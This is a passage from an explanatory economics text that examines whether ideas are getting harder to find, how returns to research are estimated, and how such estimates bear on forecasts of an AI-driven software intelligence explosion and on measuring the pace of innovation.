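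By this measure, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell by a little under half. TFP growth per researcher therefore fell 41-fold, or by just over 5% a year.

Some growth theorists explained figures like these by arguing that a larger economy makes more kinds of product, so the number of researchers working on each product may not have risen. To check this, Bloom and colleagues looked at individual products and diseases, where they could often measure progress in physical units.

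| Field | Measure of progress | Rise in research effort | Fall in progress per unit of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy since the 1930s | TFP growth | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn seed, 1969–2009 | Growth in bushels per acre | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Wheat seed, 1969–2009 | Growth in bushels per acre | 6-fold | 12-fold |
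| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Approvals per year | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 16-fold | 23-fold |

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout the period, so the whole 18-fold fall in research productivity comes from the growing research budgets of chip firms. The fall is 8-fold if the measure includes only the part of each firm's research that its patents link to semiconductors, and 26-fold on a broader definition.

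Crop yields measure technique more directly than TFP does, but farmers can also raise the average yield by using more fertiliser or by specialising, growing each crop only on the land that suits it best. The results also depend on which research is counted. When the four economists added research on pesticides and herbicides to research on seeds, the rise in effort for corn shrank from 23-fold to 5-fold, and research productivity in cotton went up slightly.

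One measure of research effort in medicine is the number of published clinical trials. By this measure, cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and then much less so. Each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Ideas in a field may therefore get easier to find before they get harder.

The least convincing test uses publicly listed companies. Bloom and colleagues took growth in a firm's sales, employment or market value as a sign of new ideas, and found that sales growth per researcher fell ninefold over three decades. But a firm can also sell more because a tariff falls or a road opens. American manufacturers sold more when the railroads reached them, apparently without changing their methods.

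### Calculating the returns to research

A more general equation allows for two ways in which extra research can disappoint:

gA = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

Here R is research effort, A is the level of technology and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how progress changes when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or make the same discoveries. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth that a given team can achieve.

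Suppose that growth has been steady for a long time. Since gA is not changing, the growth of research effort must exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas:

λ·gR = β·gA

where gR is the growth rate of research effort. Rearranging this gives the returns to research:

r = λ/β = gA/gR

This lets us calculate r from two growth rates without knowing λ or β. When growth is steady, cumulative research grows at the same rate as yearly research, so r is also the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

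Research effort in the economy as a whole rose 23-fold, or about 4.5 doublings. TFP grew by about 1.5% a year, so it roughly tripled, or doubled 1.6 times, which gives an r of about 0.35. Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 and estimated β at 3.4, which implies a slightly lower r of 0.29. The two figures differ because TFP growth slowed over the period. Their method attributes the slowdown to ideas becoming harder to find, while the ratio of growth rates does not account for it.

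The same calculation for chips gives an r of about 5, since the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times. This 5 cannot be compared directly with the 0.35, because a chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as useful. An estimate of r is meaningful only if the unit of progress is stated.

### Why returns above 1 allow an explosion

While people do the research, effort can grow only as fast as a country trains and pays researchers. Suppose instead that AI systems do all of it, on a fixed stock of computers, and that A is the efficiency of their software. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

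gA = k·A^(λ−β)

where k is another constant. Each doubling of technology multiplies research progress by 2^λ because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β because the remaining ideas are harder. Everything depends on which effect is larger.

For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, then r is 2. If the first doubling of technology takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5 months and the third takes 6. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. In reality, something the equation leaves out, such as a physical limit, would stop the process. If β is 2 instead, r is 0.5, and the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

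Growth could still explode even though r for the whole economy is 0.35, well below 1, because the threshold of 1 assumes that research effort rises only in proportion to technology. If better technology also makes the economy richer, some of the extra income can pay for more computers, and research effort may rise faster. If research effort grows m times as fast as technology, growth explodes when m·r is above 1. With r at 0.25, m has to exceed 4, so every doubling of technology must raise research effort more than 16-fold.

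### How mismeasured TFP changes the result

As an illustration, if research effort grows by 4% a year and measured TFP by 1%, r appears to be 0.25. But larger markets might account for 0.3 percentage points of the TFP growth. Alternatively, measured TFP might miss 0.5 percentage points of innovation, for example because statisticians overlooked improvements in the quality of goods.

| What actually happened | True pace of innovation | r | Rise in research effort needed for each doubling of technology |
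|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth was all innovation | 1.0% a year | 0.25 | 16-fold |
| 0.3 points came from larger markets | 0.7% a year | 0.175 | 52-fold |
| TFP missed 0.5 points of innovation | 1.5% a year | 0.375 | 6-fold |

The last column gives the point at which growth would start to accelerate. It varies much more than r does, because the required rise in effort is 2 raised to the power 1/r. Errors of a few tenths of a percentage point in TFP growth can therefore greatly affect whether an explosion seems achievable.

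Bloom and colleagues consider how much of TFP growth comes from innovation and how much from inputs moving to better uses, and they conclude that reasonable corrections would not change their basic point. They are right about the trend. If market expansion supplied three-tenths of TFP growth in every decade, growth per researcher would still have fallen 41-fold, because research effort has risen so much. But r, which AI forecasts depend on, would fall by three-tenths. If half of TFP growth came from better allocation, as Baqaee and Farhi estimated for 1997 to 2015, r would be half as large as it seemed.

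The research figures may be wrong too. The *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports that two other ways of converting spending into researchers gave a β of 2.5 and 2.6 for the whole economy, which would put r at about 0.4. Accounts of R&D may also have missed many inventors in the 1930s, such as mechanics and people working independently. If true research effort in the illustration grew by 3% a year instead of 4%, r would be 0.33. American firms also use ideas from abroad, and the appendix shows that the number of researchers in the member countries of the OECD, mostly rich countries, rose 3.4-fold after 1981. When measures of research include foreign researchers, the fall in research productivity is about as large as before, or larger.

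The formula also assumes that research caused all the growth. Research effort and TFP have both risen fairly smoothly, as output and time did in most of the cost records that economists used before they studied wartime data. Some of the productivity growth would presumably have occurred without formal research, as production workers learned from experience, and the formula would attribute that growth to research.

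### TFP in recessions and between the wars

TFP does not measure what people know. American TFP fell in the recession of the mid-1970s, although people still knew how to make everything they had made in 1973. The usual explanation is that firms kept more workers and machines than they needed, so output fell by more than the recorded inputs.

A defender of TFP can reply that this is a short-run problem, and that the ten-year averages Bloom and colleagues used remove most of it. Their evidence on transistors and crop yields, which does not rely on TFP, also shows research becoming less productive. Both replies support the claim that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, but they do less to justify an estimate of r for the whole economy. A ten-year average still includes gains from larger markets, which can continue for decades, and there is no obvious way to combine transistor counts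 and crop yields into a single measure of technology.

Economies of scale are one source of such long-lasting gains. If returns to scale are 1.1 and inputs grow by 3% a year, as in the earlier growth-accounting example, economies of scale alone would produce the 0.3 points assumed in the table above.

Changes in the workforce can matter even more. John Kendrick's standard estimates put TFP growth at 1.7% a year between 1899 and 1941. *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2015) extended the estimates from about half of the private economy to about 80%, and made a fuller allowance for workers' rising education. It put the improvement in labour quality at 0.8% a year, compared with Kendrick's 0.3%, and TFP growth at 1.3% a year. These revisions lowered the apparent pace of innovation by almost a quarter without any new evidence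 about the period's inventions.

The new estimates also changed which decades looked most inventive. The economic historian Alexander Field had called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century, but Bakker and colleagues put TFP growth at 1.87% a year from 1929 to 1941, below the 2.00% from 1948 to 1960 and the 2.23% from 1960 to 1973. The revision matters for long comparisons that begin in the 1930s, such as the one by Bloom and colleagues. They used the economist Robert Gordon's figures for the 1930s and 1940s and official statistics for the years after 1950, so part of any change between the two periods could come from the change of source.

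Bakker and colleagues also broke down TFP growth by industry. The four groups of inventions that Gordon had emphasised (electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and communication and entertainment) accounted for just under 40% of TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. Wholesale and retail trade contributed much more than electrical machinery, even though shops mostly adopt technology that others have invented. The car shows how this could happen. Customers who can drive will travel to one large shop instead of several small ones, and the large shop needs fewer assistants for the same sales. Engineers developed the car, but the saving in the shop comes from serving more customers. Economy-wide estimates of r nevertheless count that saving as a result of research.

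### Patents and growth

The research-productivity calculation relates research directly to growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, split this relationship into two steps. Using patents to measure ideas, they first estimate how many patents firms get from their research, then how much faster firms grow when they patent more. Their records cover more than four decades and all American nonfarm businesses with employees.

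Fort and her co-authors found no general decline in the first step, from R&D to patents. The average number of patents per unit of R&D rose, and a given percentage increase in R&D brought at least as large an increase in patents as before. In the second step, from patents to productivity, firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. But firms' average growth in output per worker, after allowing for growth in patents, fell over time. So the slowdown seems to have come from something other than a shortage of ideas or a weaker link between patents and productivity.

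A hypothetical firm shows why this is a problem for Bloom's method. At first its productivity grows by 3% a year, with 1 point coming from its patents and 2 from everything else. Later the same amount of research still adds 1 point, but everything else adds only 1, so productivity grows by 2%. Growth per researcher has fallen by a third, even though the firm's researchers are as productive as before.

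"Everything else" could include the expansion of markets, competition between firms and how quickly they copy each other. If market expansion once added more to firms' growth than it does now, the drop in its contribution would look like falling research productivity. Fort and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but they fit the others equally well.

Patents are a questionable unit, because firms might have started to patent smaller improvements or to patent more often for legal reasons. The steady relationship between patenting and productivity is some evidence against this, though it may partly reflect other differences between firms that patent and firms that do not. The two sets of findings may also be compatible. Fort and colleagues relate productivity growth to growth in patenting. If productivity rises only when patenting rises, steady productivity growth requires more and more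 patents, even when each patent takes no more research than before. Ideas would then not be getting harder to find, but exponential growth would still require increasing research effort, as Bloom and colleagues claim.

The disagreement has practical consequences for AI. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, points out that if the gains per researcher have fallen, adding a large number of AI researchers is the right remedy. If the slowdown has another cause, more ideas may not do much to end it, though AI that can do work besides research might remove some of the other obstacles to growth. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automating research, because machines could then build more machines.

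### Feedback between sectors

Most estimates of r treat technology as a single number, but progress in one industry often helps research in another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model innovation as a network of sectors. In their model, automated research can feed back on itself in two ways. Better technology in one sector can make research in others more productive, and higher output can fund more research. Growth explodes if these effects together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

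In a simplified example with invented numbers, two sectors can produce explosive growth together even though neither could alone. Suppose r is 0.7 in software and 0.5 in machine-building. Better software lets each computer do more research, and better machine-building provides more computers for the same money. If research effort doubles in both sectors, software eventually improves 1.62-fold and machine-building 1.41-fold. Together, these improvements allow 2.3 times as much AI research (1.62 × 1.41), which is more than the initial doubling, so the process continues. Growth explodes in this example if the two values of r add up to more than 1.

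If half the apparent progress in machine-building came from larger factories and more specialised suppliers, the true r is 0.25, and doubling research effort improves machine-building only 1.19-fold. AI research then less than doubles, rising to 1.93 times its old level, so each round of progress is weaker than the last. Overestimating r for machine-building has changed the forecast for the whole system, even though the estimate for software was correct.

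Davidson and colleagues ran what they describe as a simple simulation of their model, using recent trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity (infinite growth) within six years. Tasks that resist automation did not prevent it as long as the automation of other tasks advanced fast enough. A 5% contribution from other sectors can have such a large effect only if the system is already close to the threshold for a singularity, where small errors in estimating the returns to research matter most.

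Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops would sustain accelerating progress. The estimates are roughly 50% for better software alone, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Producing more chips requires the least new knowledge, because a second chip factory can use the same methods as the first. Forethought is therefore most confident about a loop that could work partly through ordinary expansion. If it did, faster growth in AI would be a poor guide to the pace of innovation.

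### Whether AI workers would gain from specialising

If past growth came partly from specialisation, a forecast for AI should account for whether AI workers would specialise too. Adam Smith's points about practice and about time lost between tasks apply to them only weakly. Once an AI system has learned a task, its owner can transfer the skill to every other copy of the system, and each copy can switch tasks while losing little time. A million copies of one system might therefore gain less from dividing up their work than a million people would.

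Allyn Young's example of the hammer still applies, however. A developer could train a small system for one narrow task and run it more cheaply than a general one, but the training cost would be worth paying only if enough customers needed that task. As the market for AI grew, developers could afford more of these specialised systems, and output would rise even without new training methods. A forecast of total output should include this Smithian growth as an effect of market size, because including it in r would make research seem more productive than it is.

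Specialisation could also help research itself. One group of AI systems could search the literature while others wrote programs or checked results, much as human laboratories divide their work. In the equation, this would raise λ, because adding researchers would allow a finer division of tasks. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1, also check their results with 0.75, and note that there is no agreement on the right value. The difference could be decisive for an AI forecast, because with β at 0.9, r is 0.83 if λ is 0.75 and 1.11 if λ is 1. Better organisation alone could therefore move r past the threshold. By Mokyr's test, the discoveries from a research project add to knowledge, but dividing up the project in a familiar way does not.

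Human researchers have had to specialise more over time, partly because people take so long to learn what others already know. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that the age at which inventors first patent has risen and that research teams have grown. Some of the measured β may therefore reflect the years that each new generation spends studying. AI systems might avoid most of this study time, since a developer has to train a system only once before copying it. Their returns to research could then be higher than the human record suggests, even after subtracting the growth that came from larger markets.

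## Efficiency gains in training AI models

By one estimate, methods for training language models improved so much between 2012 and 2023 that developers could match an old model's performance with 1/22,000 of the computation. But a group based at MIT tested the main improvements on small models and found a gain of less than tenfold. Much of the difference seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, and developers kept making their runs larger. Training methods therefore improved as computation grew, much as invention and trade grew together, and forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on separating the effect of better methods from that of more computation.

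### The same score with less computation

Algorithmic efficiency rises when better methods reduce the computation needed for a fixed level of performance. Suppose a developer uses 900 units of computation to train a model that scores 60 on a test. Two years later, another developer reaches the same score with 300 units, so algorithmic efficiency has tripled. If the second developer uses 900 units, the new model should perform like one trained with 2,700 units and the old methods. Researchers call this product of actual computation and efficiency "effective compute."

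In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computation needed to train a model to match AlexNet, a leading image-recognition program of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. They also cited a 2013 survey by Grace of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, where better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. Grace considered these figures optimistic, partly because fields with good measures of progress tend to progress faster.

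The best-known estimate for language models comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given performance in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, halved about every 8.4 months, with an uncertainty range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Researchers estimate how much a larger training run would have improved performance with unchanged methods, and attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. If more computation alone would have raised a score from 50 to 60, and the score rose to 70, they attribute the other 10 points to algorithms. Those 10 points also include the effect of anything else that improved, such as the training data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of estimate with total factor productivity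 (TFP).

The calculation usually assumes that a better method multiplies the value of computation by the same factor in small and large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which methods help only if there is enough computation to use them. Performance is A × T under the usual assumption and T × min(A, T) in the extreme case, where A is the quality of methods and T is the amount of training computation.

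| | T | A | Performance, usual formula | Performance, extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| After both have grown | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After only methods improve further | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Both formulas fit the first two rows equally well, just as Wright's law and a time trend fit equally well when output grows steadily. They give different results only once computation stops growing, which is the case that matters for an explosion driven by software alone.

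### Removing improvements one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested methods directly instead of inferring their effects from old results. They trained a small language model with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more computation the model needed to perform equally well.

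Most components made little difference. A newer rule for how the network's units respond to their inputs gave a 1.17-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. Changing the learning-rate schedule gave a gain of less than 5%. One of the largest gains, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal values within a steady range.

Multiplying such gains together exaggerates the total. The separate estimates for four of the components multiply to a 3.55-fold gain, but reverting all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component performs worse among modern ones than it did in its original setting, as a Model T engine would in a modern car. Similarly, in the workshop example, removing either machines or specialisation doubles the hours per article, but removing both does not quadruple them.

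They also compared their modern model, a Transformer, with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, can process all the words in a passage together, and at this small scale it needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, including better data and better ways of dividing text into units, raised the total gain to about 76-fold. That is still about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain implied by the historical models.

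### Gains that depend on scale

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. Each tenfold increase in computation reduced the LSTM's avoidable error by about 14% and the Transformer's by about 19%. By their fitted curves, every tenfold increase in a Transformer's computation multiplies its advantage over an LSTM by roughly 2.4.

The other change that mattered more at large scale was how developers divided computation between model size and the amount of training text. Influential advice from 2020 had favoured larger models, but a 2022 study showed that developers should have been adding much more text. The table shows the estimated gains for a training run at 2023 scale. Because gains multiply, the shares are calculated from logarithms.

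| Source of the gain | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total is very uncertain, because a run of that size used tens of thousands of times as much computation as their largest experiments. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as Transformers. But the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every version of the calculation, so the evidence that scale mattered is stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

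A developer that never enlarged its training runs would therefore have gained much less from the same inventions than one that did. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training methods improved perhaps 20-fold for a run of 10^16 operations, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from hardware over ten years.

Scale dependence also makes the measured pace of progress depend on which older design is the baseline. If developers keep using one modern Transformer design in ever larger runs, its efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. Its efficiency relative to a slightly older Transformer doesn't grow at all, because it is twice as efficient at every scale. By Mokyr's test of whether anyone has learned something new, zero growth is right, since the developers are extending a known technique, as American companies did when they laid more track after 1850.

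### What the estimates imply for r

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The returns to research, r, are the ratio of these growth rates, so r is 1, compared with 0.35 for the American economy. If AI did all the research, an r of 1 would be the threshold for an explosion with a fixed stock of computers.

Other estimates of efficiency growth put r well above or below the threshold. In the table, research effort triples each year and only the rate of efficiency growth varies.

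| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Only improvements that work equally well at any scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pre-training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pre-training, estimated from published models | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

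The three lowest figures are based on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. The 3-fold figure comes from Ho and his co-authors, and the 3.5-fold figure from Parker Whitfill and two colleagues. Ho published the 10-fold estimate in February 2026 for Epoch AI, a research organisation.

The estimates differ partly because some cover only pre-training and leave out later stages, in which developers teach models to reason step by step. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this later training alone was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, although reasoning models cost more to run. The estimates also cover different years, and outsiders have had little reliable information about training computation since 2024. Even for the same years, a statistical bias may inflate estimates based on published models, because the developers with the largest training runs also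 tended to use the best methods. In a 2025 analysis, Whitfill found that correcting for this bias might make estimates of algorithmic progress about ten times smaller.

The lowest figure is too pessimistic for an explosion on fixed hardware, even though developers could no longer enlarge their runs. At the scale of 2023, replacing an LSTM with a Transformer saved a great deal of computation immediately, whether or not runs grew afterwards. Another invention of that kind would do the same at today's scale. Finding it might be the harder part, because a method that is excellent in large runs can look ordinary, or even worse than its predecessor, in a small test.

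Past researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected runs to grow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if computation were fixed, researchers might look for methods that use it better. The historical rate of progress could therefore overstate or understate the rate under fixed computation.

Research effort is hard to measure too. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, but research effort has grown about 3.2-fold a year if it also includes the computers used for experiments. With efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year, r is above 1 (1.07) if only staff are counted and below 1 (0.80) if the computers are included.

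### Varying researchers and computers separately

The choice matters because AI systems could greatly increase the number of researchers without increasing the number of computers. Suppose a company doubled both and its rate of progress doubled. Doubling the researchers alone might have raised the rate by half, or it might have achieved nothing because the extra researchers would have had no computers on which to test their ideas. The company's records are consistent with both possibilities, but automated researchers would speed up its progress only in the first.

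Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in relative prices to estimate how easily companies can substitute one input for the other. The two inputs seemed to be good substitutes when they counted all research computation, but there seemed to be no substitution when they counted only experiments near the scale of the largest models. Experiments use a great deal of computation. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's computation for research and development went to final training runs.

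A company could get better evidence by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this experiment but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation or twice both. Their guesses would be weaker evidence than an experiment but would still help, because past growth in labour and computation has rarely made it possible to separate their effects.

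### The strength of the feedback

A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress that sustains itself without more computers or human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far current AI is from that point by following one round of the feedback. More research improves algorithmic efficiency, greater efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. The process accelerates if each round adds more research effort than the last, which requires

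r × (gain in capability from efficiency) × (gain in research effort from capability) > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining results from many tests. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r at 1, a doubling of research effort brings one doubling of efficiency, so those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

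They used reports from the developer Anthropic to test whether AI meets this condition. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

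Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true feedback further below the threshold. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on r. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year and research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. If efficiency improves only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%. Their conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but a different efficiency estimate could change it.

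Even a real acceleration might be brief. If a type of program already runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without improving as much at other work. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate with little effect on the economy.

### More AI workers and more capable ones

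The usual equation for research treats many weak researchers as equivalent to one good one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year students could replace a leading AI researcher. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a given stock of computers can do on those tasks.

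An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but progress is still held up by the tasks people have to do. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks. Efficiency plays the same role here as population in Kremer's model, because it increases the number of workers who can look for ideas.

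Tadepalli calculates separate returns to research for efficiency and capability. The return is 1.07 for efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The capability figure relies on the length of tasks that AI can complete, which the research organisation METR measures by how long skilled people take to do them. Tadepalli combines the growth in this length with an estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks. That estimate is weak because it comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours.

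When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

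The efficiency return of 1.07 is an average of different measurements. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test, the measurement closest to what the model requires. The other half is split equally among Ho's estimate, an estimate for image recognition, and the part of Gundlach's total that does not depend on scale. Using only the cost of running models would raise the return to 1.36, while using only Gundlach's part would lower it to 0.1. The calculation also leaves out the computers needed for experiments, so it could overstate the chance of an explosion even if its efficiency figure were right.

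### What AI developers report

Developers have begun to publish figures on how much research their own systems do. Most describe activity or inputs:

- Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic also compared its models' decisions about research with those of its researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
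- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster algorithms improved. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, just as a county can gain job titles without producing more. OpenAI's figure measures how much the company spends on AI labour. This spending suggests that researchers find the labour valuable, but it also means that research inputs are growing faster, which lowers r if efficiency keeps growing at the same rate.

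Anthropic has divided its research into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. It published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings or use the task list in their own models. Self-reported productivity gains are also hard to compare. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, far smaller than those Anthropic's staff reported, and an earlier METR trial found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

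A test by METR came closer to measuring actual improvement instead of the work that went into it. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, and compared their costs with those of human contributors, who needed about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI quickly exhausts the easy improvements, and that spending more on AI labour currently adds little. However, one small optimisation problem is limited evidence about AI research as a whole.

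### Larger training runs and larger markets

A larger training run resembles a larger market in some ways. Some training methods, like Allyn Young's hammer, are worth using only at a large enough scale. In both cases, more scale lets people get more from what they already know, and the gain is counted as technological progress in a residual. Larger runs also encourage invention, as larger markets do, because a method that cuts costs by 10% saves more money on a larger run.

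A developer can enlarge a training run by using more of one input, without any trade or finer division of labour. The gain is therefore closer to an economy of scale inside a factory than to the gains Smith attributed to a larger market. Exchange between companies is a better parallel to Young's argument. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements that organisations share can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is. An estimate based on one company's records could therefore miss the feedback that comes from sharing between companies.

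Economic historians can't rerun the eighteenth century without ocean trade, but AI researchers can still train an old design on modern computers, as Gundlach and colleagues did with one from 2012. Their final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. Comparisons at the scale of the largest models would cost far more, and only a few companies have enough computers to run them.

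## What a measure of the pace of innovation must capture

Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, calculated that conventional price indexes have overstated the rise in the price of artificial light since 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. Lighting is an extreme case, but any measure that ignores improvements in the quality of goods will miss much of what inventors do. A measure of the pace of innovation should also record an advance when it is first made, not when others copy it. It should exclude economic growth that comes from larger markets and extra machinery, and weight advances by their importance, so that an antibiotic counts for more than a new bottle cap. None of the available measures does all of this. Forecasts about AI still need such a measure, because "a century of technological progress in a decade" has no definite meaning unless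 the forecaster specifies how much progress a century contains.

### The price of light

Most of what people buy today did not exist in 1800, so there is no old price to compare with the new one. Nordhaus got around this by choosing a service that has stayed the same. People wanted light from a Babylonian oil lamp just as they want it from an electric bulb, and its brightness can be expressed in lumens in both cases. He estimated how much light each kind of lamp gave from its fuel, which leads to a simple formula:

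price of light = price of fuel ÷ light from each unit of fuel

A conventional index tracks the price of candles or oil rather than the price of light. Suppose a household pays 10 pence for an evening's light from candles, then switches to an oil lamp that gives the same light for 2 pence. If the prices of candles and oil never change, a statistician who tracks candles before the switch and oil after it will record no change, even though light has become 80% cheaper. Four switches of this size would leave the index 625 times too high. The error that Nordhaus found averages between 3.6% and 3.9% a year from 1800 to 1992, when the data end.

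Few other goods have improved as much as lighting, so nobody should apply his factor to the whole economy. Even a correct price does not isolate invention. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) presents the series in working time, which allows comparisons between societies that used different money or none. But if wages double while the lamp and the price of light stay the same, people work half as many hours for the same light. The money price of light can also fall because ships bring cheaper oil from abroad.

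Lighting has continued to improve. Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, reports that LEDs last 30 to 50 times as long as ordinary bulbs, and that switching to them everywhere would cut the electricity used for lighting by 85%. Lighting takes 15% of the world's electricity, so people could have the same light while using about 13% less electricity overall, but production statistics would show this as a smaller electricity industry.

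### Products that disappear

Statistical offices try to adjust for quality when a manufacturer replaces one model with the next. They have more trouble when a rival's product drives the old one off the market, which economists call creative destruction. The old product no longer has a price, so statisticians usually assume that its quality-adjusted price would have changed like the prices of surviving products. If the new products are a bigger improvement than this assumption implies, the statistics understate growth.

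Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2019), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, estimated the error from market shares. If new products are better value than the official figures imply, customers will move to them and the surviving products will lose sales. In a standard model of consumer demand,

missing growth = ln(survivors' share before ÷ survivors' share after) ÷ (σ − 1)

where σ measures how readily customers switch between products. For example, suppose the shops that stay open from one year to the next have 96% of sales in the first year and 94.5% in the second. With σ at 4, official figures have missed about half a percentage point of growth.

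Aghion and colleagues also found half a point a year of missing growth for American non-farm businesses between 1983 and 2013, using the opening and closing of establishments as a proxy for new and disappearing products. In the earlier illustration of the returns to research, an omission of this size raised r from 0.25 to 0.375. Most of the missing growth came from hotels and restaurants, not manufacturing. An earlier version of the study attributed most of it to better products displacing old ones, and little to entirely new kinds of product.

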